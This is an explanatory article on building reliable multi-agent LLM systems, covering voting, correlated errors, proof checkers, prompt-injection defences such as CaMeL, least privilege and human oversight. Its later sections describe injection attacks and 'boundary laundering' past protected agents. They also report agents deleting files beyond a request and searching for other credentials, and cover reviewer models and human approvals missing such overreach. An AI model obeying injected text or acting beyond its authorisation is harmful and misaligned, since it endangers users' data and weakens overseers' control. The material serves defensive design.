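| All shared | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the middle row, even a thousand workers would be wrong on 5% of tasks. Voting can also lower accuracy. When there are two possible answers and each worker is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of three workers is right 35% of the time.

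The error rate also depends on how votes are combined in the call tree. Suppose nine independent workers report to three supervisors, and each supervisor passes on only its group's majority verdict. By the study's formula, the final error rate rises from 0.09% to 0.23%, because a vote of two to one counts as much as three to nothing. If the supervisors pass on the vote counts instead, the error rate stays at 0.09%.

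### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third. The player moves one disk at a time and never places a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that made one mistake per thousand moves would have practically no chance of finishing without an error.

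The MAKER system uses a separate series of calls for every move. Each call receives the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. It discards any reply that is too long or has the wrong format, instead of trying to repair it.

The chance that voting picks the right answer is easy to derive when only two answers compete. Let *p* be the chance that a single vote is right. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins after *w* wrong votes. It contains *w* + *k* right votes, so its probability is

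*p*<sup>*w*+*k*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>*w*</sup>.

Now swap every vote in the sequence. The wrong answer wins instead, with probability

*p*<sup>*w*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>*w*+*k*</sup>.

The first sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))<sup>*k*</sup> times as likely as the second, whatever the value of *w*. Every winning sequence has such a counterpart, so the right answer's total chance of winning is larger than the wrong answer's by the same factor. One of them wins eventually, so the two chances add up to 1, and the right answer wins with probability

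*p*<sup>*k*</sup> / (*p*<sup>*k*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

If each vote is correct with probability *p* = 0.9 and voting stops when one answer leads by *k* = 3 votes, the winning answer is correct 99.86% of the time. With *p* = 0.999, the chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error would be 35% with a lead of two votes and 99.9% with a lead of three. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step.

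MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap model, with *k* = 3, and made every move correctly. Discarding odd replies helped because those replies tended to go wrong on the same steps. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Even so, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The full position fits in a short prompt, each move has one right answer that a program can match exactly, and the researchers supplied the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short ordinary program could also solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether models can carry out a long plan, and mostly left the question of whether models can find plans to later work. In most jobs, somebody has to work out the steps first, and two good replies rarely match word for word. The contract records are more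 like the puzzle, since a program can compare dates and amounts, but an ambiguous clause may make most of the votes wrong in the same way.

That problem appeared when Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the method on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces change places. The models made almost no errors on most moves but were wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. Extra votes don't help on those moves. With *p* = 0.4, the formula gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning when *k* = 3 and less than a 2% chance when *k* = 10.

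Pushkin and Abbé's own method asks the model for several votes on the next move and accepts a unanimous answer. If the votes differ, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the system counts what these predictions imply for the disputed move. A wrong move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. On a puzzle with 195 moves, OpenAI's o4-mini never succeeded with votes on single moves but solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with the new method. The method still accepts a wrong move if the first votes all agree on it.

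### When copies make the same mistake

A model that gives the same answer repeatedly may be repeating an error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. In 77% of its results on graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1, an older model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. Its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate overall.

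Anthropic's experiments of August 2026 show similar common-mode errors among agents that take actions. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of the code, which caused little harm. In another, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. Many started programs that requested a turn 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Each agent's choice might have worked if the others had chosen differently.

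A shared source can also mislead every voter at once. In one of the experiments, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a careful reader could eventually notice the contradictions. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Several copies of a Sonnet model reading the same reports would probably have voted for many of the same wrong routes.

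Groups can also fail when every report is true. Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss and then vote on a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option. Each agent also knew something the others didn't, and the full set of facts favoured the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups running on the other models in 17% to 36%. A coin toss would have been right half the time, and a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

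More scepticism would help with the lying scout but could make the second problem worse, because an agent with a decisive fact would find it harder to persuade the others. A developer can avoid part of the problem by having each worker return its facts and their sources, not just a verdict. A program can then put all the facts in one table for the orchestrator, as the contracts system does with its records.

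### Does mixing models from different companies help?

Mixing models from different companies helps somewhat, but they still share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Wrong answers picked at random would have matched a third of the time. When both were wrong, models from the same company were more likely to choose the same answer, and so were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

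Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.391, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the models always err together. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

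*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

If the average correlation φ stayed the same, a panel of any size would be worth at most 1/φ, or about 2.6, independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Unanimous verdicts were more reliable, but still wrong about one time in eleven.

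Some of these errors are debatable, because the correct label was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people also disagree about such sentences. But human annotators counted as 5.8 votes on the same measure, so ambiguity alone doesn't explain why the models agreed so much. The models on the panel are also at least a year old now.

Newer measurements suggest that a developer can choose better combinations of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing their answers to ordinary open-ended questions. Two models' answers share many patterns if they take up much less space when compressed together than separately. The researchers adjusted this measure to reflect the order of the text and not just which characters each model used. They then counted how often each pair gave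 the same wrong answer on ten unrelated tests. Shared errors fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

Even the most different pairs of models in the study shared more errors than chance would produce, and the study didn't test whether combining different models improves a vote. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) measured combined votes and found that equal weights work best when models are about equally accurate but succeed on different questions. *RAL2M* (2026) warns that several weaker models with similar errors can outvote a much stronger one. A developer should therefore measure shared errors on the actual task before paying for a panel of models, and compare the panel with its best member.

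### What different checks guarantee

Unlike a vote, which compares answers with one another, a verifier compares an answer with something else. The table lists common verifiers, starting with the one that gives the strongest guarantee.

| Verifier | What a pass guarantees | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The stated theorem follows from the permitted assumptions | A theorem that differs from the one intended |
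| Tests | The program gave the expected results on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and mistakes in the expected results |
| Rules | The output meets every written condition | A false value that meets them all |
| Second model | Nothing certain about any one answer | Errors it shares with the first model |
| Human review of a random sample | A limit on the error rate of the whole batch, at a stated confidence, if the reviewers are right | A rare error outside the sample |

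The last two rows are hard to rank. A second model can check all 400 contract records, but nobody knows how many errors it misses until someone measures this. The people who review a random sample can do so, which is why the two checks work well together.

Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. It also underrates stronger models when they correctly answer questions that it gets wrong. A firm that used one model to read the contracts and a stronger one from the same company to check its answers could therefore underestimate the first model's error rate.

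People and models tend to catch different errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traced who introduced, noticed and fixed each error in three experiments. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved more than one participant. The agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense. The human also introduced errors, mostly slips and misread status reports.

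### Proof checkers in mathematics

Mathematics has the strongest verifier in the table. In a language such as Lean, a proof is code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. The kernel doesn't use a language model, and how convincing an argument sounds doesn't affect the result.

A system with a proof checker needs only one correct attempt, whereas voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one valid proof, and the checker rejects the failures. If all the attempts fail for the same reason, the system wastes money but doesn't return a false proof.

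*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports on an agent that used this method on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It solved nine, for a few hundred dollars per problem. A simpler agent that only alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest ones. So most of the reliability came from the checker, and the more elaborate design mainly saved money. Most attempts at these problems probably failed, in which case a vote among the same models would have been useless.

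A much larger result followed in December 2026, when Google DeepMind's agents proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Ordinary whole numbers break down into primes in only one way. This can fail in larger number systems called quadratic fields, and the class group measures how badly it fails. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted several statistics of class groups. One prediction is that the class groups of imaginary quadratic fields have, on average, 2 elements that give the identity, the group's equivalent of 1, when five copies of the element are combined. Mathematicians had proved the corresponding statement for three copies in 1971, but not for five.

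新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how two multi-agent systems, Cogentic and Aletheia2, worked on a number theory problem with one human collaborator, the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Both systems ran on an internal version of Gemini 4. The results fill two papers totalling 261 pages. Cogentic also wrote the main theorems and their proofs in Lean, and the checker accepted them without any added axioms (statements assumed without proof). A reader can therefore trust those proofs without knowing how often the individual agents were wrong.

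A proof checker can also find gaps that model reviewers accept. *Stafford's conjecture on cyclicity of torsion modules* (2026) describes a proof found by a controlling agent and several workers. Separate reviewer agents checked each result before the system accepted it. When agents translated the finished argument into Lean, they had to change parts that the checker couldn't confirm. The reviewers had accepted those parts, though the gaps may have been small.

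The checker is a program and could contain a bug. For *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the Lean files, and two separately written kernels checked the main theorems. The mathematician in charge also decided which axioms the proof could use. Without that restriction, a proof could pass by assuming what it was supposed to prove.

### Did the computer check the right statement?

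A proof checker confirms that a formal statement is true, but someone still has to decide whether the statement means what it should. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both numbers have the type for natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different. A statement can also be trivially true, as "Every contract in the list has a penalty clause" is when the list is empty.

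*Coprime pairs with equal sum of divisors, assuming smooth shifted primes* (2026) describes an actual mismatch of this kind. While preparing Lean statements for an AI-generated preprint that the paper relies on, the researchers noticed that one definition allowed any natural number, which in Lean includes 0, while the proof required a number of at least 1. The difference was harmless in this case.

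In the same paper, Lean confirmed that one result follows from a hypothesis, but the check gives no evidence that the hypothesis is true. A headline calling the result "machine-checked" could easily omit that condition.

People can check a statement much faster than a proof, because the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter. In the work on Stafford's conjecture, the authors compared the printed proof with the Lean version step by step and revised the text until neither they nor the AI checks found further problems. That comparison still relies on human and model judgement, but it addresses a much smaller question than whether the whole proof is right.

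The contracts system has the same gap. Somebody could prove that the program adds the penalties of every record that expires before 1 March, but not that the firm meant "the most we could owe" when it asked about exposure, so the firm has to confirm that definition itself.

### Keeping the checker away from the working

Most tasks have no formal statement to check, so developers often use a second model as the checker and have to decide what to show it. If it reads the first model's reasoning, it can find a faulty step, but it may also be persuaded by a mistake. With only the question and the answer, it has to work through the problem independently but has less to examine.

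*ODSA* (Meng and Zhang, 2026) uses the second option. Its orchestrator never solves the problem itself. It can send a worker to try a new approach, have a worker compare several earlier solutions, or propose one solution as final. A proposal goes to a verifier, which sees only the problem and the proposed answer. The verifier is told to assume that the answer is wrong and look for the reason, for example by testing special cases. If it finds no error, the run ends. Otherwise, it writes a rival answer, the limit of 20 worker calls resets, and the orchestrator continues. The fifth proposal is final without a check, so an overcritical verifier can't keep the run going forever.

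All the roles use the same model, so the verifier shares weaknesses with the first worker even though it is isolated from that worker's reasoning. The orchestrator is therefore instructed to treat an objection as another opinion to test, and to give more weight to a worker that has compared summaries of the reasoning behind several solutions.

Meng and Zhang tested the system on 50 hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with three runs per model. The table shows average accuracy. Voting and ODSA cost about the same, 11 to 22 times as much as a single answer.

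| Method | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 42.7% | 45.3% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote | 44.7% | 49.3% | 65.3% |
| ODSA | 60.7% | 50.0% | 75.3% |
| ODSA without the verifier | 64.0% | 46.0% | 72.0% |

ODSA clearly beat voting with two of the models, partly because a correct answer can be outvoted. When at least one attempt was right, voting returned a right answer 53% to 69% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 81% to 82% for ODSA. Comparing solutions seems to have contributed more than the verifier did, since 49% to 77% of ODSA's final answers came from a comparison and at most 12% came from the verifier.

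Removing the verifier lowered accuracy for two models and raised it for the third, but all three changes were within the normal variation between runs. Meng and Zhang didn't compare their verifier with one that could see the reasoning, so the results don't show whether isolation helped. When a model reviewed its own full reasoning once and then answered again, its accuracy fell in five of six comparisons across this test and a programming test. This is only indirect evidence that isolation might help, because that method also had no separate attempts to compare.

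Isolation is easier to use when a program can compare the answers. In the contracts example, a checker that sees the record "EUR 1,100,000" next to the clause may look for the number, find it and overlook the currency. A second worker could produce its own record from the clause without seeing the first. A program could compare the two records and send any differences to a lawyer. The second worker should use a different model and a separately written brief, to reduce the risk of a common-mode error. At the first model's price, reading all 400 contracts again would cost about €1.30.

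## Who may do what when components read untrusted text?

One of the 400 contract files might contain a sentence telling AI systems to forward the whole folder to an outside address. Security researchers call it a prompt injection when a model wrongly follows text in a document or web page as an instruction. A language model receives its instructions and its documents as one stream of text, and nobody has found a reliable way to make it follow the instructions without ever obeying text in the documents. Some recent models resist nearly all the attacks in standard tests, but an attacker can keep trying until one works. The strongest protection is to limit what a component can do once it has read text from outsiders.

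### How an instruction moves up the call tree

The small model that reads the contracts can't send email, but the orchestrator that reads the model's output record may have an email tool. If the injected sentence survives in that record, perhaps in a free-text comments field, it reaches a component with more power. Security engineers call a program tricked into misusing its authority a "confused deputy". Willison (2023) applied the term to AI assistants in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* and warned that in a chain of models, the first model's output can carry the attack to the second.

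A call tree can make the problem worse in both directions. When a worker reports back, the orchestrator usually receives only its final message, so it can't check the text that misled the worker. When the orchestrator delegates a job, its brief appears where a user's request would normally be. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out, every job then looks authorised, including one the user never asked for. This matters because agents almost never correct an error that looks like an instruction, as Xie and colleagues found.

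A call tree can also reduce the problem, because a developer can give the job of reading outside text to a component that has no tools. A single agent has that text and the powerful tools in the same context.

### A reader without tools

Willison's 2023 design uses two models and an ordinary program called the controller. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other outside text but can't use any tools. To summarise an email, they work as follows:

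1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the latest email. The controller stores it as `$VAR1` and returns only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the reply as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to display `$VAR2` to the user.

The privileged model never reads the email or the summary, so instructions in either one can't reach it. Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check the answer and pass it to the privileged model.

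Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in this design in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduced the CaMeL system from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. Willison (2025) repeats their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, but an instruction hidden in the notes can make it return an attacker's address instead. The plan stays the same, but the document goes to the attacker.

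### CaMeL and the contracts

CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") keeps the two models and adds an interpreter that records where every value came from. Suppose the firm asks for the usual list of contracts by email, and also wants to send each supplier on the list a renewal offer at the address in its contract. The privileged model sees only this request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, shown here in simplified form:

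```
records = []
for file in list_files("contracts"):
    text = read_file(file)
    records.add(quarantined_model(brief, text))
matches = records with expiry before 1 March and a penalty clause
send_email(to = "legal@firm.example", body = report(matches))
for m in matches:
    send_email(to = m.contact_address, body = renewal_offer(m))
```

The interpreter runs the program and attaches tags to each value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a later system based on CaMeL, the tags record the value's sources and who may read it. When the program computes a new value from old ones, the interpreter keeps track of that too. For this program, the tags might be:

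| Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `legal@firm.example` | The user's request | Anyone |
| `text` | One supplier's file | The firm and that supplier |
| `m.contact_address` | The same supplier's file, through the quarantined model | The firm and that supplier |
| `report(matches)` | All the matching suppliers' files | The firm only |

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, an ordinary function that returns "allow" or "deny". The firm's policy for `send_email` could require that every recipient be allowed to read all the data in the message, and that the address come from the user or the firm's own supplier database. If an address comes from anywhere else, the system asks a person.

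Suppose one contract contains an instruction to send the whole folder to an outsider. The quarantined model may try to obey, but it has no email tool, and the program has no step that sends the folder anywhere. If the instruction instead makes the quarantined model return an attacker's address as the supplier's contact address, the program will reach `send_email` with that address. The address is tagged as coming from a contract, so the interpreter stops and asks before sending the email.

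The same rule would stop the other renewal offers, because their addresses all come from contracts. With 23 contracts on the list, somebody would have to approve 23 messages. The firm could avoid this by having the program look up each supplier's address in the database. Much of the work of using CaMeL is writing and updating policies like this one.

### What the tests found

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, tests CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent tasks such as handling email or bank payments and hides instructions in some of the text the agent reads. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, which lets the model choose its calls in a loop, completed 59, though a small share of the attacks on it succeeded. The comparison used an adapted version of CaMeL, which may have completed fewer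 tasks than the original would have.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in call trees. They divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialised workers under an orchestrator and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. The last column is for their own extension of CaMeL, which also controls messages between agents.

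| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Flash Lite's attack success rate without CaMeL may have been low because the model was too weak to carry out the attacks, rather than because it was cautious. It completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every frontier model tested.

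Agents complete far fewer tasks with CaMeL, but the loss seems to be shrinking. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the success rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point with the two strongest models.

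Most of the failures occurred because the model has to write the whole program before seeing any data. It needs exact descriptions of what each tool returns, and it can't add a step when something unexpected turns up. A CaMeL program would therefore miss a letter extending a contract unless it had been written to check for one.

Other defences also have trouble with tasks of this kind. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more tasks that change as the agent works, tested Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions. Under attack, the model completed 53.4% of tasks, compared with about 80% on AgentDojo, and 9.0% of attacks succeeded, compared with 1.9%.

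### How an attack gets past agents that are each protected

The few attacks that succeeded when every agent used CaMeL all exploited the same gap. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asks an orchestrator to send a colleague named Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, a workplace messaging service. A database worker fetches the applicants' details, which include an injected instruction. The orchestrator's program summarises the details and puts the summary into its brief for a notification worker. Although all three agents follow CaMeL's rules, the notification worker treats the brief as its user's request, so its privileged model reads the injected instruction and adds a step that emails the data to an outsider.

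Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering and prove that it can occur in any tree with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted text. Some request will lead an agent to call the tool and then put the result into a brief for a worker. If the tool belongs to the worker, the calling agent can put the worker's first answer into a second brief. The proof assumes only that agents are flexible enough to make such calls.

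Multi-CaMeL closes the gap by splitting each brief into an instruction and a set of variables:

```
mail_worker(
    message   = "Send the list to the address provided.",
    variables = {"list": report(matches), "address": "legal@firm.example"}
)
```

The worker's privileged model receives only the message. The interpreter blocks the call if any part of the message depends on a tool's output. The variables keep their tags when they pass to the worker. The method covers trees in which each worker has one caller. Agents that exchange messages as equals or write to a shared forum would need further rules.

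### What CaMeL does not prevent

An injected instruction can still change the data, for example by making the quarantined model record "no penalty clause" for a contract that has one. The contract would then drop off the list, and no policy would block this, because the program ran as planned. The attacker can't add a step to the program but can influence which of the planned steps it takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which extends CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through screenshots, found that altered images and fake cookie banners could influence an agent's steps in this way even when several models checked the screen. CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, and the extra checks raised this to 6.57 times.

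The interpreter can also fail to record where a value came from. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to false and changes it to true only if a contract has a penalty clause. If the contract has none, the line that changes `urgent` never runs, and `urgent` may keep its trusted tag even though its value depends on the contract's contents. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies this weakness and concludes that CaMeL doesn't give a sound guarantee for every program an agent might write. Multi-CaMeL uses an extended version of the same interpreter and has the same weakness.

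Some proposals aim to make the programs easier to check. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing Python with a language designed for security, because several Python features make programs hard to analyse in advance. *CaMeLoT* adds checks on the plan using temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. For example, a rule could require a lawyer to approve any renewal offer before it goes out.

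### Giving each worker only what it needs

Many harmful actions don't involve an attacker at all. An agent can misread a request or try too hard to finish a job. Least privilege, an old rule in computer security, limits the damage in both cases by giving each component only the permissions its job requires. For the contracts, they might be:

| Component | Can read | Can change or send |
|---|---|---|
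| Contract reader | The text of one contract | Nothing |
| Code interpreter | The finished records | Nothing outside its sandbox |
| Currency tool | Currency codes | Requests to one exchange-rate service |
| Mail tool | The list and the renewal offers | Messages to addresses in the supplier database, up to 50 a day |
| Orchestrator | The user's request and the names of stored results | Calls to the components above, within the run's budget |

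Each component should have its own credentials, such as a password or access key that works only for its job. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes a case from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 in which a user approved the removal of three named virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, chose three others without asking, and deleted the work on them. If its key had covered only the three named machines, it would have received an error. The component also shouldn't be able to reach any other keys. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other keys.

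A sandbox limits the damage further, but it doesn't check whether a permitted action is appropriate. If it allows email, an injected instruction can still cause the system to send confidential data in a plausible message, so *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends combining a sandbox with checks on each call. Removing a worker's file-editing tools doesn't make it read-only if it keeps a shell, because shell commands can also change files.

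Spending limits stop runaway calls but do little against a single harmful command, which may cost almost nothing. For irreversible actions, such as deleting files or sending messages, the usual last safeguard is a person's approval.

### Should a worker inherit its caller's permissions?

It is safer to start a worker with no permissions and add the ones its brief needs than to let it inherit the orchestrator's. Most briefs need far less access than the orchestrator has. A worker that looks up expiry dates, for example, doesn't need permission to send email, even if the orchestrator has it. Inheritance also makes a hijacked or careless worker as dangerous as the orchestrator. It is more convenient, though, because the worker can start at once and won't stop halfway for lack of access.

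Current coding agents mostly do the opposite. In Codex, workers inherit the session's sandbox policy, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. A developer can define a read-only worker, but if the user changes the permissions during a session, the new setting overrides any stricter setting in the worker's own file. A user who switches to full access to run one command may therefore give full access to every worker that starts afterwards. The default is fairly strict, though, with no network access and a sandbox that usually covers only the current project, according to OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation*.

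Claude Code's built-in workers also inherit the main conversation's permissions, with some tools removed, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. Two of them, one for exploring code and one for planning, can't use the tools for writing or editing files. A worker defined by a developer gets nearly all the available tools unless its definition file lists the ones it may use. The developer can also have it work on a separate copy of the code.

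### A worker that deleted a user's files

In July 2026 the developer Joey Kudish reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had finished his task correctly and then begun a cleanup he hadn't asked for. By his account, which Ticong reports, the main agent gave a worker a wrong or incomplete path, and the worker started deleting files from Kudish's home directory. He recovered them from backups.

OpenAI investigated a handful of similar reports. According to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), the deletions most often happened when users had turned on full access and ran Codex without a sandbox or automatic review. He explained that the model tried to change the setting for the home directory's location to a temporary folder, but mistakenly deleted the home directory instead.

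Kudish doesn't mention in his published account which permissions he had set. A sandbox limited to the project folder would have stopped the worker, since a home directory normally lies outside that folder. Read-only access would also have stopped it, but a worker that has files to clean up needs to be able to delete them. A request for approval would have helped only if Kudish had noticed the wrong path. CaMeL's separation of the two models wouldn't have helped by itself, because the path came from the main agent, not from an outsider's text. According to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), Codex now checks the target of a deletion before carrying it out.

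### When nobody reads the approval requests

Willison predicted in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence for his prediction, because most of the commands are probably harmless. A better test would be whether people notice dangerous commands.

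Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what it told them was a coding study. Once in each session, the software replaced a permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so these figures may understate how often real users would reject such a command.

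Claude Code's automatic reviewer, a model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers rejected only six that the reviewer had allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls, so neither the agent's arguments nor instructions injected into a web page can reach it directly. It also checks each brief before a worker starts, while it can still compare the job with the user's request. When the worker finishes, the reviewer checks the worker's actions and adds a warning to the report if something looks wrong.

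But the reviewer is a model and makes mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the missed cases, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic both developed and tested the reviewer, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

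Asking less often may also make people more careful. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that difference must come from plans being easier to disagree with, but a plan also gives the user one substantial decision instead of dozens of small ones. *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) presents a file system for agents that reduced interactions with the user on 112 routine tasks without lowering the success rate. For the renewal offers, the firm could put all 23 suppliers, addresses and offers in one table and mark any address that differs from the database. A lawyer is more likely to read that table than to examine 23 separate requests.

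## Is a system of separate parts easier to oversee than a single model?

A system of parts leaves a record wherever one component calls another. An auditor who doubts the total in the contracts example can read the brief, the 400 records and the few lines of Python that added up the amounts. A single model's answer comes from billions of calculations that nobody can yet fully interpret. But the record helps only if people can judge the separate steps and the company running the system lets them see it. Experiments give mixed evidence on whether people can judge the steps, and Sakana AI doesn't let them see the record for Fugu, its commercial orchestrator.

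### Dividing thought into small tasks

The idea that people could check many small steps more easily than one large one is older than today's language models. *Factored Cognition*, a project of the nonprofit research lab Ought, starts from a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and may hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes but works so fast that its answer arrives at once. If the person calls 100 copies and each copy calls 100 more, 10,101 people do about 2,500 hours of work in total, though none works for more than 15 minutes.

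Ought uses the term "factored cognition" for breaking thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks. This could make oversight easier because a person can check 15 minutes of work, but probably not 2,500 hours of it.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano built a training method on the same idea, called iterated distillation and amplification:

1. A person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of a model. This is the amplification.
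2. Developers train a new model to give the same answers directly. This is the distillation.
3. The new model replaces the helpers, and the process starts again.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested a version of this in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, on five algorithmic problems such as finding the shortest path through a network. A simple program stood in for the person, and the model learned to solve the problems without seeing the correct answers. But these problems were easy to divide. The method assumes that people can also divide hard questions about the real world, and that the new model will copy the group's good judgement without learning unwanted behaviour in training.

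### Supervising the process

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, argues more broadly that developers should divide a task into steps that people understand and supervise each step, rather than train a system by rewarding good final results. Engineers couldn't launch the James Webb Space Telescope many times to learn from the results, for example, but they expected it to unfold correctly in space because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them.

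Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons for supervising steps. For some tasks, such as forecasts decades ahead, nobody can wait for the results. And a system trained on a measure of results may learn to score well without doing the job. In the contracts system, a reward for complete records would encourage the system to make up missing dates, but a supervisor who checked each date against its clause would notice them.

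Some experimental evidence from mathematics suggests that supervising intermediate steps helps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) found that feedback on final answers alone produced about as many right answers as feedback on every step. But some right answers rested on faulty reasoning, and cutting their share from 14.0% to 3.4% required feedback on the steps, or a reward model that had learned to imitate such feedback. These were steps in one model's written solution, so the benefit doesn't depend on having separate components.

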